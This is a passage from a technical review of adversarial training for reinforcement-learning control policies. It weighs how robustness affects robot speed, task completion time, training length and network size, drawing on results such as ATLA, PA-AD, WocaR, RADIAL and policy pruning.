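|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ordinary training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Boosted adversarial training | 418 | 249 | 164 |
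| Varied starting states | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |

Boosted training raised the policy's average score in the normal kitchen by 12 percent and multiplied its score under attack by about nine. For policies that had first trained with a varied group of partners, the score rose from 393 to 454 in the normal kitchen and from 32 to 194 under attack. The normal score rose in all six layouts for both kinds of policy, so the added robustness caused no measurable loss of reward here.

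Extra training time can't explain the gain, because the comparison policies had it too. Variety in starting states alone doesn't explain it either, because policies trained on the same mixture without the imitation stage scored slightly lower in the normal kitchen than those with extra ordinary training. Loose imitation may make the policy's actions more random, so it explores more and finds better ways to cook, but Wang and Liu did not test this explanation separately.

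RADIAL lost a third of the normal score and gained little protection. A misplaced onion makes a large change to a few numbers in the observation, which RADIAL's small budget doesn't cover. Boosted training had an advantage because it used the same kinds of changes as the test. The attack was also approximate, since it estimated the effect of each change separately and combined the most harmful ones. A more thorough search could find kitchens that lower the scores further, so the policies may be less robust than their scores under attack suggest.

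## Slower movement and longer task completion

After adversarial training, a policy can complete a task just as reliably but take longer. In the river example, the detour takes 8 steps instead of 4. A car can leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, a walking robot can slow down, and a policy trained to avoid abrupt changes in its commands may turn and accelerate less sharply. Robustness can also save time, because a robot that stumbles less often spends less time recovering.

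Most of the evidence in the earlier sections consists of returns and success rates, which don't show how long a task took.

### How different measures treat time

Suppose a standard policy reaches its goal in 100 steps and a robust one in 140, both with a success rate of 100 percent. If the goal earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, their returns are 0.37 and 0.24, a drop of 33 percent. With no discount but a penalty of 0.001 per step, the returns are 0.90 and 0.86, a drop of 4 percent. The robust policy takes 40 percent more steps in both cases, so the delay can't be calculated from the loss of return without knowing the exact rewards and discount factor.

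A success rate does depend on speed if there is a time limit. *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (2026) allows 60 seconds per episode in training and 120 in testing, so a robot that needs 100 seconds would fail under the first limit and succeed under the second. The paper also uses success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · Lᵢ / max(lᵢ, Lᵢ)

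Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, Lᵢ is the length of the shortest path and lᵢ is the distance the robot travelled. A robot that succeeds but travels 15 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 0.67. A robot that follows the shortest path at half speed still scores 1, because SPL depends on distance and not on time.

### Taking apart the return of a walking robot

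Hopper's reward counts both staying upright and forward speed. Ignoring the tiny charge for effort, an episode of L steps at an average speed of v metres per second returns about

L · (1 + v)

In Li and colleagues' experiments, min-max training lowered Hopper's natural return from 3,081 to 2,101. The table shows four hypothetical robots that would all score 2,101. It assumes that the standard robot never falls, although we can't confirm this from its return alone.

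| Robot | Steps before the episode ends | Average speed | Return | Time to cover 8 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,000 | 2.1 m/s | 3,081 | 3.8 s |
| Slower | 1,000 | 1.1 m/s | 2,101 | 7.3 s |
| Falls earlier | 682 | 2.1 m/s | 2,101 | 3.8 s |
| Slower and falls earlier | 800 | 1.6 m/s | 2,101 | 4.9 s |
| Faster but falls earlier | 525 | 3.0 m/s | 2,101 | 2.7 s |

All four robots pass the 8-metre mark before their episodes end, and one gets there sooner than the standard robot. A study would have to report the speed or episode length alongside the return to show which of these happened.

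Walker2d and Ant raise the same problem, since they also earn reward for staying upright. HalfCheetah earns no such reward and its episodes don't end when it tips over, so a large drop in its return mostly means slower running. On robots with a larger penalty for effort, stronger motor commands could also lower the return, even if speed and the number of falls stayed the same.

### Keeping a larger distance

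*ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) studied a simulated car that follows another car on a highway. The policy first learned to imitate the simulator's built-in driver, which keeps a headway (the gap divided by the following car's speed) of 2 seconds. An adversary then took control of the car in front and tried to cause collisions. Limits on that car's speed and acceleration ensured that a good driver could avoid every collision.

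In some versions, the team added a loss term that penalises the policy for choosing different actions from the original driver. The table compares the policies in ordinary traffic and against new adversaries trained to defeat each one.

| Training | Mean headway | Mean gap | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, new adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original driver | 1.99 s | 57 m | 0 | 800 |
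| Fixed adversary | 21.08 s | 585 m | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed adversary, extra loss term | 3.30 s | 82 m | 55 | 2,490 |
| 25 learning adversaries, extra loss term | 1.99 s | 57 m | 0 | 78 |

Against a fixed adversary, the policy learned to avoid collisions by dropping more than half a kilometre behind. An extra loss term cut the headway to 3.3 seconds, but the policy overfitted to that adversary, crashed in ordinary traffic too, and did worse than the original driver on every measure in the table. With 25 adversaries that kept learning during training, the policy kept the original headway and had 90 percent fewer collisions with new adversaries.

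Kuutti and colleagues did not measure travel time, and headway is a poor substitute. A car that stays 21 seconds behind the car in front drives just as fast as it would 2 seconds behind, and arrives about 19 seconds later however long the trip is. If the gap keeps growing, the delay grows too. The average difference in speed between the following car and the car in front rose from 0.02 to 2.1 metres per second in the most cautious version, which suggests that the following car was steadily falling behind.

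*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports that a robust policy drove more efficiently and had fewer collisions than policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Designers can also set a safety margin directly in the reward. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) varied the "discomfort distance", the margin the robot should keep around pedestrians. The robot frequently hit people when this distance was zero and often ran out of time when it was more than 0.1 metres. The training involved no adversary, but the result shows how widening a safety margin can reduce collisions but cause delays.

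More varied training doesn't have to slow a robot down. In *TASC* (2026), a robot trained with crowds of different sizes crossed a crowd about 1 second faster than one always trained with seven pedestrians. It also ran out of time less often, in 0.3 to 0.4 percent of episodes compared with 1.3 to 2.0 percent. The team trained the fixed-crowd policy only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

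### Fewer goals in the same time

In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to drive to a randomly placed goal. Each time a robot reached its goal, a new one appeared, until the episode ended after 1,000 steps. The number of goals reached per episode therefore measures how quickly the robot works, although it also falls if the robot gets stuck.

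The adversary altered the robot's commands to steer it to a different place. Adversarial training raised the number of its own goals the robot reached per episode from 0.96 to 5.72 under attack, but lowered it from 11.5 to 9.44, or 18 percent, when there was no attack. That drop works out to 106 steps per goal instead of 87. The loss was about the same in two other versions of the test, which placed the robot's goal and the attacker's farther apart.

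The size of this loss is uncertain. The number of goals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.97 before adversarial training and 3.21 after it. Only three of the five training runs produced a robust policy, so some of the lost goals may come from the runs that failed.

In the three successful runs, the robust policy chose the strongest possible command much more often than before. A robot that moves this way might overshoot its goal and have to turn back, which would explain the extra steps, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. They warn that such abrupt control wears out mechanical parts.

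### Legged robots that walk better

In the most direct measurement of completion time on a physical robot, the adversarially trained policy finished faster. Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, built TopA, a two-legged robot 70 centimetres tall and weighing 20 kilograms. It had to walk an indoor course of about 100 metres with tiled and wooden floors, door frames and narrow corridors. The robot took about 6 minutes with the policy trained without adversaries, an average of 0.28 metres per second, and 3.1 minutes with the adversarially trained policy, an average of 0.54 metres per second.

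The adversary falsified the robot's speed commands and its sense of which way is down, and pushed its feet. Training began with 1,000 iterations without an adversary. The team then trained the adversary for 200 iterations and the policy for another 200, and repeated this five times.

In simulation, the team pushed the robot's torso with a constant force of up to 30 newtons along each axis and recorded how long it stayed up, in trials of at most 10 seconds. The robot stayed up for an average of 8.48 seconds without adversarial training and 9.71 seconds with it. The team also measured how closely the simulated robot followed speed commands. In the next table, the error combines forward, sideways and turning speed, and the torque measures how hard the motors worked.

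| Command | Error, without adversary | Error, with adversary | Mean torque, without | Mean torque, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, 0.5 m/s | 0.76 (fell) | 0.34 | 23.2 | 27.0 |
| Backward, 0.35 m/s | 0.47 | 0.52 | 28.5 | 31.7 |
| Right, 0.5 m/s | 0.33 | 0.23 | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Left, 0.5 m/s | 0.34 | 0.28 | 25.9 | 29.0 |
| Turn anticlockwise, 1 rad/s | 0.35 | 0.30 | 23.4 | 25.5 |
| Turn clockwise, 1 rad/s | 0.35 | 0.26 | 23.4 | 24.6 |

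In these tests, adversarial training made the policy use more torque but did not slow it down. The adversarially trained policy followed five of the six commands more closely. It used more torque in every test, by 5 to 12 percent in the five tests where neither robot fell.

The largest improvement is the least reliable, because the robot without adversarial training fell during the forward test. *FastStair* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to run up stairs, warns that the moments before a fall inflate the maximum speed error. Those moments could also raise an average error. In the same study, training the robot to choose safer footholds made it follow speed commands less accurately, so the team added a second training stage to recover the accuracy.

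The 100-metre result is hard to generalise. Maslennikov and colleagues give one approximate time per policy, with no measure of variation. TopA's reward has 14 terms, and the one with the largest positive weight rewards matching the commanded speed, not moving as fast as possible, so the time depends partly on the speeds the robot was told to walk at. The adversarial phases also gave the policy 1,000 extra training iterations. If the other policy stopped after the first 1,000, longer training could explain part of the gain.

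Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, found that the timing of attacks affects how cautious a robot becomes. One adversary disturbed the robot's observations and commands at every step. Another was penalised for each attack, so it learned to save its attacks for vulnerable moments, such as the approach to a staircase. As the attacks grew stronger, the policy trained under constant attack got steadily worse in undisturbed conditions and fell behind one trained with domain randomisation. The policy trained against selective attacks lost much less performance. The team's explanation is that a robot under constant attack learns to be defensive all the time.

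At the standard attack strength, the selectively attacked robot had a speed error of 0.195 metres per second without disturbances, compared with 0.206 for domain randomisation. The error doesn't distinguish moving too slowly from moving too fast, so it doesn't show which robot would finish first. On physical stairs, the success rate rose from 45 to 85 percent over 20 trials per policy, but Zhang, Cao and colleagues report no crossing times.

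*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo, 2025) also omits completion times and reports only success rates. In the study, a simulated four-legged robot learned to get past an obstacle that moved to block it. When the adversary started out acting almost at random and became more purposeful during training, the robot later succeeded in unfamiliar mazes three times as often as with standard adversarial training. Robots trained with static or randomly moving obstacles never succeeded. Without completion times, readers can't tell whether the robust robot was quick or very slow.

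### Speed under domain randomisation

Studies of domain randomisation measure speed more often. They have no adversary, so they can't show the drawbacks of adversarial training, but they show how preparing for varied conditions can slow a robot down.

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained racing drones to fly around a figure-eight track with seven gates for 12 seconds. During training, they varied each physical parameter by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent from its measured value. The table shows the results for the smaller of their two drones.

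| Variation in training | Simulated speed | Gates passed, simulated | Physical speed | Gates passed, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 m/s | 46 | 6.5 m/s | 5–7 |
| 10% | 8.5 m/s | 46 | 7.1 m/s | 38–39 |
| 20% | 7.6 m/s | 43 | 6.5 m/s | 35–36 |
| 30% | 6.9 m/s | 41 | 6.4 m/s | 37 |

In simulation, training with 30 percent variation instead of none lowered the drone's speed by 22 percent and its return by 24 percent, but it passed only 11 percent fewer gates. The slower drone made up some of the lost time by taking a shorter path, flying about 2.0 metres per gate instead of 2.3. Estimating the delay from speed or return would therefore make it look about twice as large as it was. Some variation was essential on the physical drone, because the policy trained without any soon missed a gate.

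A policy can also make slower progress without flying more slowly. A general policy, trained to fly both the small drone and a larger one, flew the small one at the same average speed as the 30 percent policy, about 6.4 metres per second. It passed 31 gates, compared with 37 for the 30 percent policy, because it took a longer path.

When only the track varies, the loss of speed can be very small. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a policy on a track whose gates moved to random positions within set limits. On the normal track, its lap time was 2.21 percent longer than that of a policy trained without the changes. The policy trained with the changes completed 97.5 percent of runs on the test tracks with the largest changes.

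The loss of speed can also depend on the controller's design. Jia, Roche and How (2026), in *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, trained two controllers for a simulated four-legged robot, each with and without domain randomisation. One builds each joint's motion from repeating waves and adjusts them as the robot moves, while the other sets the joint angles directly. At a commanded speed of 4 metres per second, randomisation slowed the wave-based controller from 3.87 to 2.86 metres per second and the direct one only from 3.86 to 3.78. It also eliminated falls, which had ended two of eight runs with the wave-based controller and one of eight with the direct one. Each speed comes from a single trained policy and excludes runs that ended in a fall. Randomisation slowed neither controller at commanded speeds of 1 and 2 metres per second.

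## Training length and network capacity

A robust policy may earn less reward than a standard one because it hasn't trained long enough, or because its network is too small to be both accurate and steady. In either case, the designer could recover the lost reward by using more compute.

### Slow learning and poor solutions

In a hypothetical example, a standard policy earns a reward of 5,000 after 2 million training steps, and two robust policies each earn 3,000. The first robust policy reaches 4,000 after 4 million steps and 4,500 after 8 million, while the second still earns about 3,000 after 8 million. Their rewards were the same at 2 million steps even though the first was still learning slowly and the second had stopped improving.

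More training helps only the first policy. The second may be stuck at a poor solution, as in Li and colleagues' two-state problem, or it may already be the best policy for its objective, as with the agent that takes the detour at the river. The learning curve is flat in both cases, but a comparison with a better method can distinguish them, as when BARPO beat min-max training both with and without an attack.

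### Training a second network as the attacker

Adversarial training can be slow because the attacker has to learn too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* presents alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Andam and colleagues call SA-ATLA. Like Pinto and colleagues' method, ATLA trains the policy and the attacker in turn, but its attacker falsifies observations. Each time the policy changes, the attacker needs fresh episodes to find the new weaknesses.

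The attacker's task can be harder than the policy's. In the version of Ant used in these studies, the policy reads 111 numbers and outputs eight torques, but the attacker has to output 111 false numbers. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, made this task smaller with an attacker called PA-AD. It works as follows:

1. A network called the director looks at the true state and picks the torques it wants the robot to apply.
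2. A gradient search finds the false observation, within the budget ε, that brings the policy's output closest to those torques.
3. The robot acts on the false observation, and the director receives the negative of the robot's reward.
4. The director updates its network and repeats the process.

Only the director learns from experience, and on Ant it outputs eight numbers instead of 111. The reduction is larger in video games, where the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting every pixel. The search in step 2 needs access to the policy's network, which a trainer has but a real attacker may not.

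PA-ATLA alternates between training the policy and training the PA-AD attacker. On Ant, the choice of training attacker made a large difference. The ATLA policy earned 3,765 against the kind of attacker it had trained with, but only 220 against PA-AD. The PA-ATLA policy earned 3,694 and 2,986 against the same two attackers. But PA-AD isn't always the stronger attacker. Against an ordinary HalfCheetah policy, ATLA's attacker lowered the return to −660 and PA-AD only to −356.

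*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares how much training several methods need on the same type of graphics card. The table gives simulated steps, in millions, and training time.

| Method | Hopper, steps | Hopper, hours | Ant, steps | Ant, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
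| ATLA | 5.0 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.0 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2.0 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 8.7 |

Ordinary PPO trained for 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and for 10 million on Ant. ATLA and PA-ATLA update the policy and the attacker in turn, so if these totals include both networks' experience, the policy learned from only about half of it.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

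WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, avoids the extra episodes by calculating how much damage an attacker could do. The same four researchers developed PA-ATLA and WocaR. For a given policy, let A(s) be the set of actions that some false observation within the budget could make it take in state s. The worst-case value of taking action a in state s, when the next state is s′, is

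Q_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′)

If several next states are possible, the right-hand side averages over them. Suppose an action earns 1 point now, γ is 0.9, and the policy's intended next action is worth 8. If a false observation could make the policy take an action worth 3 instead, the worst-case value is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With the intended action, the value would be 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. The policy can raise the worst-case value by avoiding s′, or by acting steadily enough there that no false observation can cause the worse action.

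Training with PPO repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy without interference and record what happens.
2. For each next state, calculate the range of torques that a false observation could produce, much as RADIAL does.
3. Use 50 gradient steps to find the torques in that range with the lowest estimated worst-case value.
4. Update a network, the worst-case critic, towards the value given by the formula.
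5. Update the policy to increase PPO's ordinary objective and the critic's estimate, and to reduce SA-PPO's penalty.

The penalty counts more in states where a bad action would do the most harm. In the video game Pong, for example, the penalty counts more when the ball is close to the paddle.

As with RADIAL, the calculated range can be too wide, which makes the estimated worst-case value too low. The estimate can also be too high if a learned attacker misses the most harmful attack.

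The Walker2d agent trained with PA-ATLA learned to move by jumping on one leg, while the one trained with WocaR walked with its body lowered. Liang and colleagues suggest that the jumping policy may have overfitted to its attacker.

### What longer training recovered

Liang and colleagues also trained the slower methods for fewer steps. The next table gives natural return followed by the worst return under random noise and four attacks, including the two kinds of learned attacker. The short runs lasted 2 million steps, or 7.5 million on Ant, and the long runs used the step counts in the previous table.

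| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 / −660 | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| PA-ATLA, short | 5,023 / 3,085 | 3,429 / 1,458 | 3,047 / 1,987 | 4,533 / 1,765 |
| PA-ATLA, long | 6,289 / 3,840 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| ATLA, short | 4,817 / 1,856 | 3,265 / 1,135 | 2,664 / 1,544 | 4,249 / −349 |
| ATLA, long | 6,157 / 2,576 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 5,359 / 220 |
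| RADIAL, short | 4,683 / 2,197 | 3,687 / 1,036 | 2,143 / 1,078 | 4,379 / 157 |
| RADIAL, long | 4,724 / 2,674 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| WocaR | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

After the short runs, PA-ATLA's natural return was 29 percent below PPO's on HalfCheetah, 32 percent below on Walker2d and 20 percent below on Ant. Longer training reduced these gaps to 12, 7 and 4 percent, so most of the initial gap on these three robots was due to slow learning. On Ant, a third more steps raised PA-ATLA's natural return by 21 percent, so the policy may still have been improving when training ended. On Hopper, PA-ATLA had a higher natural return than PPO after the short run.

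Doubling the training helped RADIAL much more on Walker2d than on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, its natural return rose from 2,143 to 5,251, 17 percent above PPO's. RADIAL may therefore have scored low on this robot in the studies by Li and colleagues and by Andam and colleagues because it was trained too briefly, though those teams may also have used different settings. On HalfCheetah, its natural return rose by less than 1 percent and remained a third below PPO's. More steps might still help, but these results show no sign of it.

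Longer training doesn't always make a policy more robust. With longer training, ATLA's natural return on Walker2d rose by 44 percent, but its worst return fell from 1,544 to 1,224. The policy had more time to learn to walk and to adapt to its own attacker, but PA-AD could still exploit weaknesses that this attacker had missed.

On the three smaller robots, the comparison with PPO favours the long runs, because PPO trained for only 2 million steps and might also have improved with 5 million. The comparison is fairest on Ant, where PPO and the long runs all had 10 million steps in total.

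The ATLA and PA-ATLA policies use an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, while the PPO policy uses a network without memory. An LSTM can compare a false observation with earlier ones, which may help it resist attacks. It can also be slower to train, so some of the gap after the short runs may come from the network rather than the adversary.

WocaR provides more evidence that robust training doesn't have to be slow. After 2 million steps, its natural return was 15 percent below PPO's on HalfCheetah, 7 percent below on Walker2d and 14 percent above on Hopper. On Ant it was 2 percent below. The paper's comparison of training times lists 7.5 million steps for Ant, but another passage gives WocaR the same number of steps as PPO, which would be 10 million.

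On four Atari games, WocaR's natural score was 0 to 8 percent below that of an ordinary deep Q-network. WocaR took 18 hours to train on 6 million frames. With the same number of frames, RADIAL took 17 hours and the version of SA-PPO's penalty built for these games took 35.

WocaR's robustness is less certain than its speed. Its worst return on Walker2d was 2,722 here, 1,064 in Li and colleagues' tests and 185 against Andam and colleagues' strongest attackers. The PA-ATLA results also lack independent support. Both papers by this team report the same averages but different standard deviations. Under PA-AD, for example, the standard deviation for HalfCheetah is 673 in the first paper and 273 in the second.

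Some loss also remains whichever method is used. Liang and colleagues trained WocaR with 40 different weights on the worst-case value. Higher weights raised the return under attack but lowered the natural return. They report that the weight doesn't affect whether training converges, so this loss seems to come from the trade-off between the two goals rather than from slow learning.

Researchers can't yet calculate from theory how many steps would be enough. Sample-complexity results bound the data an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy, but the standard ones for robust Markov decision processes assume a finite set of states and actions. Dividing each of a hopper's eleven observed numbers into ten ranges would produce 100 billion states. A policy network learns to hop from a few million steps because it applies what it learns in one state to similar ones. Results for finite sets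 can help compare the difficulty of robust and ordinary planning, but they don't predict when a neural network will stop improving or whether it will get stuck.

### Why a smooth network may need more parameters

A network's capacity, usually measured by its number of parameters, limits how complicated a function it can represent. A robust network has to give the right answer at each training example and change its output only gradually between examples. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that meeting the second requirement can take many more parameters. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) summarises their result as showing that a network can fit n examples with about n parameters, but needs at least on the order of n × d to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of values in each example.

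For the carrier robot's steering network, n is 2,705 laser scans and d is 541 distances, which gives about 1.5 million parameters. For the gesture network, about 1,826 training images of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours give about 359 million. These are rough estimates, because the theorem describes how the requirement grows and doesn't give an exact threshold. The requirement is also only a minimum, so a network with enough parameters can still be jagged if its training doesn't favour a smooth solution.

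The result is harder to apply to a policy trained by reward, because such training has no fixed set of examples. A hopper that trains for 2 million steps sees 2 million observations of eleven numbers each, so n × d is 22 million. But PPO discards each batch of observations after updating the policy on it. If n is instead the size of one batch, say 2,048 observations, n × d is only about 22,500. A policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, like Pinto and colleagues', has about 5,100 parameters for this robot. That is over 4,000 times too few by the first count and about four times too few by the second.

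A policy also has no single correct torque to reproduce at each observation, since several ways of moving may earn the same reward. The observations don't vary freely in all eleven dimensions, because a hopping robot's joint angles and speeds depend on one another. Bubeck and Sellke's result is a reason to test larger policies, but it can't be used to determine how large they should be.

### Larger networks for driving, gestures and steering

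Lechner and colleagues used 456 trained networks to revisit the question from their 2021 robot study. They tested larger networks, vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate), smoother activation functions, a stronger penalty on large weights, and adversarial weight perturbation. This last technique disturbs both the network's inputs and its weights during training, so that the network learns to work even if its weights are slightly wrong. All the networks learned from labelled examples instead of reward.

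The first task was to steer a car from camera images, using recordings of a human driver as training data. The basic convolutional network had 0.44 million parameters, a larger version had 7.7 million, and a vision transformer had 2.0 million. The team trained them with perturbation budgets from 0 to 8 colour steps and tested each in a simulator, with 100 drives in each of four conditions. The training data covered summer and winter but not autumn and night.

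In these driving tests, greater capacity reduced the damage from adversarial training but didn't come close to removing it. With large budgets, the larger convolutional network and the transformer left the road less often than the basic network did. No network trained with a large budget could drive safely, whereas most of those with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter drives without a crash. Adversarial training also made driving worse at night and especially in autumn.

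Larger networks got their best result on the gesture task. The team fine-tuned six image classifiers pretrained on other photographs, then tested their ordinary accuracy on 459 new images. They measured accuracy under attack on a held-out part of the original dataset, with attacks limited to 8 colour steps. The table lists ordinary accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent. ResNets are convolutional networks and ViTs are vision transformers.

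| Network | Parameters | Standard training | Trained at ε = 2 | Trained at ε = 8 | ε = 8 and weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24 million | 93.5 / 2.3 | 76.0 / 55.3 | 51.8 / 60.7 | 41.4 / 47.6 |
| ResNet101 | 43 million | 85.9 / 3.8 | 76.1 / 54.8 | 41.7 / 43.9 | 41.7 / 44.2 |
| ResNet152 | 58 million | 87.2 / 4.4 | 75.8 / 66.7 | 41.7 / 44.5 | 41.7 / 44.2 |
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 94.1 / 0.8 | 83.3 / 48.0 | 41.1 / 43.9 | 66.6 / 61.4 |
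| ViT-Base | 86 million | 82.3 / 11.7 | 84.5 / 61.4 | 54.6 / 48.0 | 80.0 / 76.0 |
| ViT-Large | 304 million | 85.9 / 20.8 | 89.6 / 67.1 | 47.2 / 58.0 | 88.9 / 89.7 |

The largest transformer had an ordinary accuracy of 88.9 percent after training with weight perturbation at the full budget, compared with 85.9 percent after standard training. A designer committed to that network therefore loses no ordinary accuracy by making it robust. But the smallest transformer reached 94.1 percent with standard training, so a designer who is free to choose the network gives up 5.2 points for robustness.

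The second comparison better measures how much robustness reduces performance in practice. With standard training, the largest transformer may have overfit, since such a big network can easily do so on fewer than 2,000 images. Adversarial training may have limited the overfitting, which would make it appear not to reduce performance in a comparison restricted to that network. The first difference is also small compared with the variation between the five training runs, which had standard deviations of 2.5 and 3.1 points.

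The good result depended on more than network size. At ε = 8 without weight perturbation, the largest transformer scored only 47.2 percent on the new images. With weight perturbation, the transformers improved steadily with size, but all three ResNets failed. Many of the failed networks probably learned to predict "idle" for every image. That prediction is correct for 41 percent of the new images and about 45 percent of the original ones, close to the scores in the table. An attack can't change it. These networks settled on a poor solution even though some had more parameters than networks that learned the task.

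Lechner and colleagues conclude from the three tasks that the harm to ordinary accuracy outweighs the gains from the newer techniques by an order of magnitude. That conclusion is too harsh for the largest transformer. Compared with the best standard network, it is 5.2 points less accurate without an attack and 88.9 points more accurate under one, so by the earlier formula it breaks even if about 6 percent of images are attacked. It also meets the 80 percent accuracy that the team considers acceptable on the new images, but the team didn't test it on a robot. They measured robustness with a fairly simple gradient attack, and a stronger one might lower the gain.

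In the third task, using a larger network made almost no difference to how much accuracy adversarial training took away. The team repeated the 2021 steering experiment with networks of 0.36, 1.4, 3.2 and 5.7 million parameters. Under standard training, the smallest network reached 83.2 percent accuracy and the largest 85.2 percent. At safety level 2, they reached 76.3 and 78.5 percent, losses of 6.9 and 6.7 points. At level 3, the losses were 31.4 and 31.3 points. At level 1, the three larger networks all scored between 77 and 79 percent.

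The two largest steering networks have more than the 1.5 million parameters estimated from Bubeck and Sellke's result, yet accuracy didn't jump at that size. This weakens the idea that the level 3 network failed in the 2021 study because it was too small. Short training is also an unlikely explanation, because the safety-trained networks went through the data 2,000 times and the standard ones only 20 times. One possible cause is that the interval calculation is too pessimistic, which adding neurons doesn't fix.

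### Removing weights from a policy

In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) studied reduced capacity by pruning connections, which means setting their weights to zero, in policies trained by reward. The paper's main theorem covers false observations and assumes a feedforward network, activation functions with limited slope and, for robots, a fixed amount of randomness in the torques.

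The proof starts from Zhang and colleagues' bound, in which the most an attacker can take away is proportional to D, the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. Pedley and colleagues replace D with a quantity that is easier to calculate:

D ≤ c · L · ε

Here c depends on how random the torques are, and L is an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change as the observation changes. L is the product of the activation functions' slopes and a measure of the size of the weights in each layer. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these measures, so it can't increase L or the bound on the attacker's damage.

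But pruning can still increase the actual damage, despite the paper's title. Suppose two neurons both carry the observed value x, and the output is 5x − 4.9x = 0.1x. An error of 1 in the observation changes the output by 0.1. If pruning removes the second connection, the output becomes 5x, and the same error changes it by 5. Pruning has lowered the measure for this layer from 7.0 to 5.0 but made the network 50 times as sensitive.

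The bound is also very loose. In the experiments, the torques have a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ is 0.99. For a false observation at a distance of 0.075, the bound is informative only if L is below about 0.03. Above that, it allows a loss greater than the largest possible difference between any two policies. With L that low, moving the observation by one unit would change the average torques by at most 0.03, which is probably too little for a robot to keep its balance.

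A second theorem adds what pruning costs. It compares the pruned policy's return under attack with the natural return of any reference policy, such as the best one. The shortfall is at most

(natural shortfall before pruning) + α · c · S · ‖Δθ‖ + α · c · L′ · ε

The factor α comes from Zhang and colleagues' bound and depends on γ and the largest reward. ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change to the weights, S measures how strongly the policy's output responds to that change, and L′ is the value of L after pruning. As pruning removes more weights, the second term tends to grow and the third falls. If pruning removes every weight, L′ is zero because the policy no longer responds to any observation, true or false. Removing the smallest weights first keeps ‖Δθ‖ small.

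Both theorems apply to a network whose other weights stay fixed. During training, those weights can grow after each round of pruning and make L larger again.

Pedley and colleagues trained Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah policies for 50 million steps, using PPO with SA-PPO's penalty. Each policy network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Pruning began a quarter of the way through training and increased gradually. For each robot, the team reports the pruning level with the highest average of natural and robust return. The table gives the results of removing the smallest weights, relative to the unpruned policy.

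| Robot | Weights removed | Natural return | Return under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.24 |

The pruned policy kept only about 7,000 of the roughly 71,000 weights in a HalfCheetah network of this size, yet it matched the unpruned policy's natural return. The unpruned network evidently had more capacity than it needed for this robot, and pruning it made the policy more robust to the attacks tested. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's result, which concerns how many parameters a network needs to fit its examples smoothly. A policy that never had to fit millions of separate observations can do without many of its weights.

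These gains are uncertain, partly because the team chose each pruning level using the same results it reports, which favours levels that did well by chance. The paper's recommended levels are also inconsistent. The text gives 30 to 50 percent for Walker2d and describes a collapse in robustness beyond 50 percent, but the table of best levels lists 70 percent for this method.

Pedley and colleagues tested four pruning methods on three robots. In seven of the twelve cases, the worst run scored below the unpruned baseline under attack, which doesn't support their claim that the gains persist across training runs. On Walker2d, removing the smallest weights left the worst run at 53 percent of the baseline score, and a variant of the method left it at 22 percent. None of the four reported attacks used a network trained to choose the false observations, the kind of attack that did the most damage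 to SA-PPO in Liang and colleagues' tests.

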